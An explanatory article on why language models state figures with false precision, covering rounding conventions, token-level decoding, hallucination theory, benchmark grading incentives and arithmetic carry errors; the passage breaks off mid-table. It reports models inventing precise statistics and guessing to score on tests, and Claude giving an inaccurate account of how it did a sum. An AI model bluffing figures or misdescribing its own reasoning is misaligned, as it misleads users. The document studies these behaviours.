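# False precision in numbers produced by language models, and training models to match precision to evidence

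## What false precision is and how many digits evidence supports

False precision means stating a number more precisely than the evidence allows. Scientists, accountants and reporters have long done it, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what share of Britain's amateur choirs rehearse in a church, and it answers "37.4%", though nothing in its training or the conversation narrows the figure beyond "somewhere between 20% and 55%". By the usual convention, a written number is accurate to within half a unit in its last place, so a reader may fairly take "37.4%" to mean between 37.35% and 37.45%. That range is 0.1 percentage points wide, while the range the evidence supports is 35 points wide, 350 times as wide. The answer could still be close to the truth, since 37.4 is near the middle of the wider range. But the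 reader can't tell it from a figure that somebody counted, and people tend to trust exact figures more.

People's habit of reporting too many digits comes partly from software. *How much precision in reporting statistics is enough?* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2015) points out that statistical programs print a preset number of decimals regardless of how precisely the data were measured. The same program gives three decimals for patients' average age, recorded in whole years, and for their average blood acidity, where small changes matter clinically. In *Missing the point*, a study of decimal places in journals, only around half of the percentages followed published guidelines, and the most common fault was too many decimals. The guidelines allow sensible exceptions, so the study warns that this figure probably overstates the problem. Language models learn from human-written text that contains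 these surplus decimals.

### Accuracy, precision and a few other terms

Accuracy is how close a stated number is to the true value. Precision is how finely someone states the number, as shown by its digits or the width of its range. If the true value is 41%, "about 40%" is accurate but not very precise, while "62.83%" is precise but far from accurate. Metrologists, who study measurement, also use "precision" to mean how closely repeated measurements agree, which is different from how many digits a number has.

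Significant figures are the digits of a number that carry information about its size, leaving out zeros that only mark its scale. They are a better guide to precision than decimal places, because the number of decimal places changes with the unit. *Too many digits* (Cole, 2015) compares two published average birth weights, 3465.31 grams and 3.05 kilograms. Both have two decimal places, but the first has six significant figures, which gives the average to the nearest hundredth of a gram. The second has three, which is about right.

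A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess. An interval gives a lower and an upper bound with a stated probability of containing the true value, for example "between 20% and 55%, with 90% confidence". Sources call it a confidence interval or a prediction interval, depending on the setting. Without the stated probability, a reader can't tell whether the bounds almost certainly contain the true value or are only a rough guess at the middle of the plausible range.

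Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If a forecaster gives a thousand 90% intervals and about 900 contain the true value, the intervals are well calibrated. The share that contain the true value is called their coverage. Calibrated intervals can still be uninformative. A forecaster could also reach 90% coverage by giving very wide intervals on nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong one on the tenth, so good scores for intervals penalise width as well as misses.

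### Where to stop writing digits

The usual rule is to round a number to the decimal place where its uncertainty begins. This is normally the standard uncertainty, a standard deviation that describes how far the true value could reasonably lie from the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the estimate about two times in three.

A crowd estimate of 12,437 people with a standard uncertainty of 3,000 should be reported as "about 12,000", because the uncertainty is in the thousands. Rounding changes the estimate by 437, which is about 15% of the standard uncertainty.

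In its international guide to measurement uncertainty, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) explains how to calculate the uncertainty that a display's resolution adds. If a display shows values in steps of δ, the true reading is equally likely to lie anywhere in a band of width δ centered on the displayed number. This adds a variance (the squared standard uncertainty) of δ²/12, which is the average squared distance from the middle of the band. A scale that shows whole grams therefore has a standard uncertainty of 0.29 grams from its display alone. Rounding a written number has the same effect, and variances from independent errors add up. The crowd estimate has a variance of 3,000², or 9 million, before rounding. Rounding it to the nearest thousand adds 1,000²/12, or about 83,000.

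| Round to the nearest | Result | Variance added | Share of the 9 million already there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12,440 | 8 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 12,400 | 830 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 83,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.3 million | 93% |

Rounding to the nearest thousand raises the standard uncertainty from 3,000 to about 3,014, so the dropped digits carried almost no information. Rounding to the nearest ten thousand, which gives "about 10,000", nearly doubles the variance and loses real information. These figures are averages over all the numbers one might round. Rounding 12,437 to 12,000 shifts it by 437, close to the largest possible rounding error of 500, but this adds only about 2% to the estimate's expected squared error.

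Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012*, reached the rule by simulation. Clymo drew 8,000 random values from a bell curve with a mean of 39.615 and a standard error (the standard uncertainty of an average) of 1.33, then counted how often each digit appeared in each place. Only 3 and 4 appeared in the tens place, and 9, the true digit, was clearly the most common in the units place. In the tenths place, where the true digit is 6, every digit from 0 to 9 appeared between 751 and 851 times, close to the 800 expected by chance, so that digit carries almost no information.

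Authorities disagree by about one digit, mostly over what to do when the uncertainty begins with a small numeral, because rounding then matters more. By the formula, rounding to the nearest thousand adds 8% to the variance when the uncertainty is 1,000, but only 0.1% when it is 9,000. Cheng, Stephen and Yücel (2026), in *Practical guide to statistical reporting in optical imaging*, therefore keep one digit of the standard error in most cases and two when it starts with 1, though one of their worked examples wrongly rounds a mean of 1.56 to 1.5. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) keeps two digits for uncertainties whose first three digits fall between 100 and 354, which would make the crowd 12,400. JCGM's guide allows at most two digits of uncertainty in ordinary use, so it would also permit 12,400. Clymo's rules and Cheng and colleagues' rule give 12,000, so all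 four sources drop the "37".

Trailing zeros can be ambiguous. Someone who reads about a crowd of "12,000" can't tell whether it was counted to the nearest thousand or to the last person. Writing "about 12,000" or giving a range shows that the number is approximate.

The choir question needs one more step, because the chatbot has no standard uncertainty to start from. Under JCGM's guide, if one knows only a lower and an upper bound, one treats every value between them as equally likely, so the variance is the squared width of the range divided by 12. For 20% to 55%, that is 35²/12, or about 102, and the standard uncertainty is about 10 percentage points. The midpoint is 37.5%. So "about 40%" is a fair answer, and "37%" is defensible under the rules that keep an extra digit after a leading 1, but none of the rules support the ".4". Giving the range is better still, because "37%" on its own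 looks accurate to within half a point.

The rule applies only at the end of a calculation, because rounding at every step lets errors build up. A chatbot that feeds one estimate into another should keep the spare digits until the final answer. The rule also accounts only for known uncertainty. Clymo notes that bias, and sometimes plain mistakes, may often affect an average more than a lack of precision does. A survey that reached only church choirs would give a misleading average for choirs in general, even if the number was rounded correctly.

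### How a language model comes to write a number

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a short run of digits. Meta's Llama 3 handles digits in groups of three, according to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026). From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. "37.4%" might arrive as "37", then a decimal point, then "4", then the percent sign. After "37", the decimal point and the percent sign each have some probability, and the choice between them determines how precise the answer looks. No separate step works out the uncertainty and trims the digits to match. A model can learn to stop at "37%", or to write "roughly", when the evidence is weak, but only if training teaches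 it to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of data and adjust its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which continues text and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, such as requests with good replies, and then reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. Some rewards come from human preferences, and for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and answers as an assistant. Whether it answers the choir question with a precise percentage or a range depends partly on those examples and rewards.

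### Invention, miscalculation and unsuitable inputs

A figure like "37.4%" looks the same whether the model invented it, miscalculated it, or calculated it correctly from inputs that don't fit the question.

An invented number has no survey or calculation behind it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in answers about scholarly papers, lists made-up statistics and measurements as a separate error type. It also records false page and table numbers, including a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article and one to table 19 of a paper with four tables. Even experts had trouble catching invented references, and one noticed a problem only because the errors were in the expert's own name.

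In a miscalculation, the model starts from real data but gets the wrong figure. Suppose a user pastes in a survey in which 46 of 131 choirs rehearse in a church, and the model writes 37.4% instead of 35.1%. Loose marking can hide such errors. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) re-marked models' answers on a test of clinical calculations that had accepted any final number within 5% of the truth. They checked the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. The arithmetic had to be correct to the number of digits shown, up to two decimals, so a model that wrote 10.65 had to be right to within 0.005. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The error categories are more durable, and many of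 them don't involve arithmetic. A model can use yesterday's blood test instead of today's, or mistake a value's unit for another, and still do the arithmetic correctly.

Arithmetic may even be the smaller part of the problem. *FinMMDocR* (2025) tests models on financial questions about long documents. The researchers examined 100 errors and found that only 5 were computation mistakes, while the most common kind was misreading the document. The proportions may differ on other tasks, but this result is a reason not to treat false figures as mainly an arithmetic problem.

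Researchers often group several of these faults as "numerical hallucination". *Benford's Curse* (2025) observes that the term has no accepted definition and uses it for miscounting, miscopying and swapping numbers as well as for fabricated values. The loose label makes it easy to confuse a wrong number with a coarse one. As an example of the problem, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a model that might put the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. Since 5.7% rounds to 6%, the answer is correct to the nearest whole number, and it would be falsely precise only if the model wrote "6.0%".

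A correct calculation can still give a misleading figure if its inputs are rough or unsuitable. If 49 of 131 choirs in a survey rehearse in a church, the share is 37.4%, correct to the last digit shown. But even if the choirs were chosen at random, a sample of 131 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the figure should be rounded to 37%. The European Food Safety Authority warns in its *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* that calculations based on expert judgement will produce results with many significant figures, and tells assessors to round them. Rounding would not fix the survey result if all 131 choirs belonged to a church-music federation or answered thirty years ago, because the figure would describe the wrong choirs. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the division would still give 37.4%.

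## How a model writes a figure it does not know

A model invents a figure after starting a sentence that needs one. Suppose a chatbot without a search tool has started its answer to the choir question with "The share of Britain's amateur choirs that rehearse in a church is". People usually write a sentence like that only when they have a figure to end it with, so the training text probably contains many such sentences that end in a number and few that end in "not known". The model therefore gives most of the probability to tokens that begin a number.

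The first digits set the rough size. A model may have some basis for these from articles about choirs and church halls, and might put most of the probability on numbers between 20 and 55. Suppose it writes "37". Whether a percent sign or a decimal point comes next depends a good deal on the kind of text. Newspapers tend to give whole percentages, while survey reports and journal articles often add a decimal place. If 70% of the percentages in survey reports have one decimal, a model that imitates them well will put about 70% on the decimal point, whether or not it has any information about choirs. If it writes the decimal point, it must then choose a tenths digit, and with no basis for preferring one, it gives each about 10%.

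The probability of a whole numeral is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each computed from the digits before it. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) writes this rule out for numerals of a fixed length. A chatbot's numerals have no fixed length, so the product also includes the probability of stopping:

P("37.4%") = P("37") × P(".", after "37") × P("4", after "37.") × P("%", after "37.4")

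Suppose a model writes "37" with a probability of 3%, then follows it with a percent sign 30% of the time and a decimal point 70% of the time. Suppose also that it always stops after one decimal place and that all ten digits are equally likely there. Then "37%" has a probability of 3% × 30%, or 0.9%, and "37.4%" has a probability of 3% × 70% × 10%, or 0.21%. The rounded answer is more than four times as likely as any one of the answers from "37.0%" to "37.9%". But those ten answers together are more likely than "37%", so the model usually writes a decimal. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, writes the decimal point every time after "37" and so produces an answer less probable than "37%".

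If every tenth of a point from 20.0 to 55.0 is equally likely to be the true share, "37.4%" has a 1 in 351 chance of being correct, or about 0.3%. Of the 351 possible values, 100 begin with 3, ten of those begin with 37, and one of those ten is 37.4. The evidence narrows down the first digit, by ruling out shares below 20% or above 55%, but not the second or third. All three digits look the same on the page, and once the model has written them, it uses them to predict the rest of the text. It may well go on to write "up from 31.2% a decade earlier".

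### The distribution behind the single answer

The user sees only one value, but before the program picks any tokens, the model's probabilities define a predictive distribution, a probability for every value the number might take. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) argues that a model writing numbers token by token can approximate almost any such distribution, so the format does not force it to put all the probability on one value.

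An invented figure can look like a remembered fact, but asking the model again sometimes exposes it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether the spread of a model's possible answers is already present inside it before it writes the first digit. They used Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model that writes every digit as a separate token. They gave it series of numbers separated by commas and stopped after the last comma, before the model had written any of the next number. Most of the series were artificial. These were about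 66,000 waves, bumps and noisy sequences, on scales from −1 to 1 up to −10,000 to 10,000. They estimated the distribution of the next number by having the model write it 100 times for each series.

They then trained probes, small separate networks that estimate a quantity from the model's internal activity. Each probe took as input the activity in the last eight layers at the final comma. One part of the probe predicted the number's order of magnitude and another predicted its value on that scale. Without this split, the largest numbers would have dominated the training.

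The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On the series between −1 and 1, their average squared error in predicting the mean of the model's 100 answers was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for simply guessing the average of the series. A typical error was therefore about 0.08 (the square root of 0.006) on a scale two units wide, so the probes could predict roughly where the answer would fall but not its second decimal.

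The results for spread matter more here. Piskorz and colleagues trained other probes to predict intervals for the model's answers:

| Intended share of the model's answers inside the interval | Actual share, across the four scales |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 48.2% to 52.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% to 91.3% |
| 95% | 95.4% to 96.1% |

The model's internal activity therefore contained a good estimate of how much its own answers would vary. These percentages are shares of the model's answers, not of the true next values, and a model whose answers agree closely can still be wrong. The researchers also compared the greedy answer and the mean of the 100 samples with the true values. The squared error was 0.0668 for the greedy answer and 0.0555 for the mean, so a user who saw only the greedy answer would have got a worse estimate than the model's own distribution could supply.

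The probes did worse on real data, which included series of US births and airline passengers. Intervals meant to hold 90% of the model's answers held 88.5% when the probe was trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets it had not been trained on, and 67.7% when it was trained only on artificial series. The probes also have to be retrained for each model.

Piskorz and colleagues tested models on predicting the next term of a series printed in the prompt. They did not test producing a statistic about choirs, which is a different task. If the finding also holds there, a model often has some of the information it would need to stop at "about 40%", but ordinary decoding does not use it.

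### A lean towards small digits

A model with little basis for choosing a digit may still favor some digits over others. Benford's law describes the first digits of many real-world quantities, such as populations and prices. The probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which gives about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and examined whether models learn it and use it where it doesn't apply.

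Most natural tests can't show whether a model is biased toward small digits, because the correct answers contain more small digits. Researchers therefore built seven kinds of problem, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences, in which the correct answers contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. An unbiased model would also use each digit about 10% of the time. They tested six open models. In the answers from one of them, Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce.

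The skew was larger where the model went wrong. In Mistral-7B's incorrect answers, the first digits that differed from the correct answer closely followed Benford's law. In an example from another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to double the last term of a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, but it took 1.81 to be the last term. It picked the correct term in a sequence ending in 1.05.

To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers measured how strongly individual neurons, the small units of the network, promoted each digit. Summed over a whole model, these measurements had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The digit 1 became rarer in all four models on all four tasks. When Mistral-7B was asked to find roots to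 the nearest whole number, the share of 1s in its answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

Accuracy hardly changed. It rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, fell in four and stayed the same in one, and no change was larger than 1.5 percentage points. On simple equations, the intervention turned 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from wrong to right, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% must have gone from right to wrong. Almost any disturbance to a network would flip some answers in both directions. The test shows that these neurons influence how often the model writes a 1, but it is weak evidence that the preference for small digits causes many of the errors. *Benford's Curse* nevertheless presents it as causal evidence. The paper is more careful about the link from training text to digit bias, and notes that proving it would require experiments during training.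 The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

Favouring small first digits may be sensible when inventing a statistic about an unfamiliar quantity, because typical real-world amounts begin with 1 more often than with 9. This reasoning gives almost no help with later digits, such as the tenths digit after "37". Under Benford's law, a number beginning 370 is only 2.4% more likely than one beginning 379. If a model's bias does reach the tenths digit, "37.1%" will be somewhat more common than "37.9%" across many invented answers, but nobody could detect the bias from a single answer.

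### Avoiding round numbers

A reader can guess that a round figure such as 40% is an estimate. Some evidence suggests that training a model to act as an assistant makes it avoid round numbers, though it comes from a rather different task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) studied how models respond when asked for a random whole number between 1 and some limit. No answer is better than another, so a model that followed the request well would give every number the same probability.

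Earlier researchers asked models the same question many times and counted the answers. Ansari computed the probability of each number directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model stops there. The stopping probability matters because "1" is also the beginning of "17". The study covered 18 families of open models and compared the base model with the instruction-tuned version in 15 of them.

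In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread probability less evenly than the base model. The difference was most extreme in Google's Gemma 3 4B. With a range of 1 to 30, the base version spread probability fairly evenly, but the tuned version put a probability of 0.9996 on 17. Other tuned models concentrated probability on other numbers.

Round numbers nearly disappeared after tuning. For each group of numbers, the table gives the median share of probability it received, divided by the share it would receive if probability were spread evenly. A value of 1 means no preference. Ansari left out the two ends of each range because models avoid those for other reasons.

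| Range | Multiples of 10, base | Multiples of 10, tuned | Other multiples of 5, base | Other multiples of 5, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

The last row is the most reliable because, with the ends removed, there are nine multiples of 10 between 1 and 100 but only one between 1 and 20. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may carry human habits of number choice, but could not check this because developers have not published that data for any of these models. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Ansari used one main wording of the request. The base and tuned models also needed different prompt formats, which could account for part of the difference.

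Ansari's experiment can't show whether tuning also makes models avoid round numbers when they invent statistics. Someone who asks for a random number may well find 40 disappointing, so a tuned model may have learned to give a number that looks more random. A question about choirs doesn't call for a random-looking answer. Tuning also evidently doesn't remove round numbers everywhere, since models asked how confident they are in an answer tend to give round percentages. But a request for a statistic may still trigger the same habit, because a figure that isn't round seems more like a measurement.

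This concentration on one number can also make guesses harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates when asked for a birthday three times, which showed that it was guessing. The tuned Gemma model, asked for a number from 1 to 30, would answer 17 nearly every time, although 17 is no more correct than any other number in the range. If tuning has the same effect on an invented statistic, the model will repeat the same figure each time it is asked, and will appear to know it.

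### Why a model answers at all

A model could instead say that it doesn't know the figure, but it often fails to, partly because of pre-training. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, that no pattern in the training text can reveal. They proved that a calibrated base model will state false facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data, even if the data contain no errors. "Calibrated" here means roughly that the model's probabilities match how often different kinds of statements appear in text.

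Statisticians have long known that if a fifth of the people's birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, about a fifth of those in further text will probably be new. A model that imitates the text must therefore keep producing birthdays that were not in the sample, and it cannot distinguish the one correct date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

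s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the second and third terms each come to about half a percentage point, so a well-calibrated base model gets at least 19% of its answers wrong.

A model can't work out a statistic that one choir federation published once from other facts, much as it can't work out a stranger's birthday, although the statistic is less arbitrary because the model can guess its rough size. Arithmetic is different because its answers follow a system. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why pre-training should lead to errors on facts of that kind, so miscalculation needs another explanation.

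A finished chatbot need not give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. It would imitate its training text poorly, but post-training can move a model away from imitation. They argue that it doesn't move models far enough, because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten prominent tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth might give partial credit. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

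They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) With a confidence of 60%, a guess earns 0.6 points on average under plain grading and loses 0.6 under the penalty. With a confidence of 90%, it earns 0.9 and 0.6.

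OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the argument, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than the newer model on accuracy alone, despite being wrong almost three times as often. Deducting only 0.04 points per wrong answer brings the two about level, and any larger deduction favours the newer model.

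The comparison shows that accuracy scores can hide a great deal of guessing, but not that they caused it, since the two models differ in other ways. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Its proof about grading concerns the best strategy for a given test, and a developer's training need not follow that strategy. The paper's explanation of why models risk an answer is plausible, and its remedy would be easy to try.

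### Whether grading explains the extra digits

Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, and contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". The same contrast applies to the choir question, where the answer could be "37.4%" or "between 20% and 55%". But rewarding guesses does not necessarily reward decimals, because that depends on how the marker treats a rounded answer.

Assume again that every tenth of a point from 20.0 to 55.0 is equally likely. Three marking rules then treat the two guesses quite differently:

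| The marker accepts | Chance for "37.4%" | Chance for "37%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the exact figure, written with one decimal | 1 in 351 | 0 |
| Anything within 5% of the true value | 37 in 351 | 37 in 351 |
| Anything true to the number of digits stated | 1 in 351 | 10 in 351 |

Only the first rule rewards the decimal. Under the second, which the clinical calculation test described earlier used for its final answers, the decimal does not affect the score. The third makes the rounded guess ten times as likely to score, so a model trained under it would learn to drop digits. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why a model guesses, but it explains the extra digits only where graders require them.

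Kalai and colleagues' mathematics for arbitrary facts gives each question one correct answer, a set of wrong ones and "I don't know", with no place for an answer that is true but coarse. They acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different sizes or between degrees of uncertainty. The way figures are written in the training text is a simpler explanation for the decimal in "37.4%". It would produce the decimal even in a base model that had never been graded on a test, and post-training would have to remove it.

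The proposed penalty doesn't remove the problem either. With t = 0.75 and a marker who accepts anything within 5% of the true value, "37%" and "37.4%" each have about an 11% chance of being accepted and lose about 2.6 points on average. The model scores best by saying "I don't know", although "between 20% and 55%" would tell the user more. A marker who accepted any range containing the true value would create the opposite problem, because "between 0% and 100%" would always earn full marks.

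## How a model miscalculates without a calculator

Language models without a calculator get some arithmetic wrong, even though arithmetic follows rules and doesn't require guessing, as a stranger's birthday would. A wrong answer usually has the right number of digits and the right first digit or two, and often the right last digit. This is probably because a model works out the rough size of an answer and its exact digits by partly separate methods, so when one fails, the other still makes the result look right.

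Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models that had to answer without tools or written working. These models score far below the current best. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested three leading models on 31 October 2026, let them write out their working, and found no mistakes in sums of numbers with up to 100 digits or products of numbers with up to 20 digits.

### Rough size and exact digits

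Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the addition 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path approximates the sum, and another works out its last digit. An estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, the nearest number ending in 5. If the estimate were 88 instead, the nearest would be 85, which is wrong by ten but has the correct last digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the computation they had traced. A model's account of its own mental arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the answer. Anthropic warns that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

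Inside several models, researchers have found numbers represented as positions on a set of circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share the same position. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle with period 2, at 7 on the one with period 10 and at 17 on the one with period 100. Comparing it with two other numbers shows why a model might need several circles:

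| Period | Angle of 16 | Angle of 17 | Angle of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 252° |
| 100 | 58° | 61° | 97° |

The circle with period 100 separates 17 from 27 but hardly from 16, so a small disturbance there could turn 17 into 16. The circles with shorter periods clearly separate 17 from 16 but can't distinguish it from 27. Other work, summarised by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, adds a straight-line trend that grows with the number and combines with the circles to form a helix, or corkscrew shape.

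In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates with these circles. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers changed the circles to encode a different sum, the model tended to name the month that matched the new sum. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get this effect, so the model may also use something other than the circles.

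Feucht and colleagues also copied part of the model's internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition. The model then tended to write 14, as expected, but 114 also became more likely. They suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place for months, because those sums are always small. Whatever the cause, 114 has the right last two digits but the wrong size, as one would expect if the model represents the two separately.

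### A carry close to the boundary

A model writes a sum from left to right, so it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. People avoid this problem by adding from right to left. Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied it in *The Shape of Addition* (2026), using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, with some random error, and then rounds it down.

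They call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. For any column,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. The model's estimate is Φ plus an error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

Suppose three choir federations have 3,147, 1,228 and 2,127 members, for a total of 6,502. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry from the tens and units. The tens digits add up to 8 and the units digits to 22, so Φ is 0.8 + 0.22, or 1.02, and the correct carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 4, so the model should write 5. But if it estimates Φ as 0.99, it carries nothing, writes 4 and gets 6,402.

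The probability of carrying one too few or one too many is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the chance that a value from a bell curve lies more than x standard deviations above the mean. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. With that value, the chance of an error depends very strongly on how close Φ is to a whole number:

| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
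| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 42% |
| 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% |

The choir sum has a distance of 0.02, so the model would get the hundreds digit wrong about a third of the time. But the estimate of σ comes from ten-digit numbers, and the noise in such a short sum may well be lower. If the third federation had 2,177 members instead, Φ would be 1.52, and only an error of nearly ten standard deviations could change the carry.

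The measured error rates followed this pattern, peaking near whole values of Φ and staying low between them, and the formula explained 80% of their variation. The researchers also trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's last layer. The digit computed from these two readings was correct 86.7% of the time. Substituting only the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while substituting only the true carry raised it to 96.0%, so more of the errors came from the carry.

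In a further test, pushing the model's internal activity toward a higher or lower carry changed the digit it wrote. Answers that were already wrong and near a boundary needed a smaller push than stable, correct ones. This is fairly good evidence that the account holds for Qwen3-4B, which writes every digit as a separate token. Models that write several digits at once may work differently.

### Many carries in one sum

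Much larger models have had the same weak point. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, since replaced, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Many of the errors were at what they call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, including anything carried into it, and so just misses or just produces a carry. In the terms used above, Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. About a fifth of columns are like this.

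If each close carry fails with probability p, independently of the others, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Sums of 50-digit numbers typically have ten close carries, so with a 2% failure rate the probability would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. It would be 96% for 10-digit numbers, which have about two close carries, and 67% for 100-digit numbers, which have about 20.

To test whether failures are independent, the researchers picked sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first failure. If failures are independent, the probability of getting exactly i right before the first failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last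 close carry, so independence is only approximate.

The formula from *The Shape of Addition* also suggests that some close carries are riskier than others, since a Φ of 1.01 is much nearer the boundary than 1.09. If Φ is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 for these carries, the noise estimated for Qwen3-4B would make about 20% of them fail. A 2% failure rate corresponds to a σ of about 0.005, a tenth of the Qwen3-4B estimate.

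Models in these tests sometimes gave answers that were far off because they added the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011, which is more than eight times too large. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments like this, while most of Claude Opus 4.1's were failed close carries. A reader would probably notice a misalignment in a six-digit sum but not in an 80-digit one.

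GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues suspect that a leftover group of one or two digits makes the columns harder to line up.

### Multiplication errors

Long multiplication is largely repeated addition, so it might produce the same carry errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had no tools and at most ten tokens for the answer, so they couldn't write out their working.

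| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the correct digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
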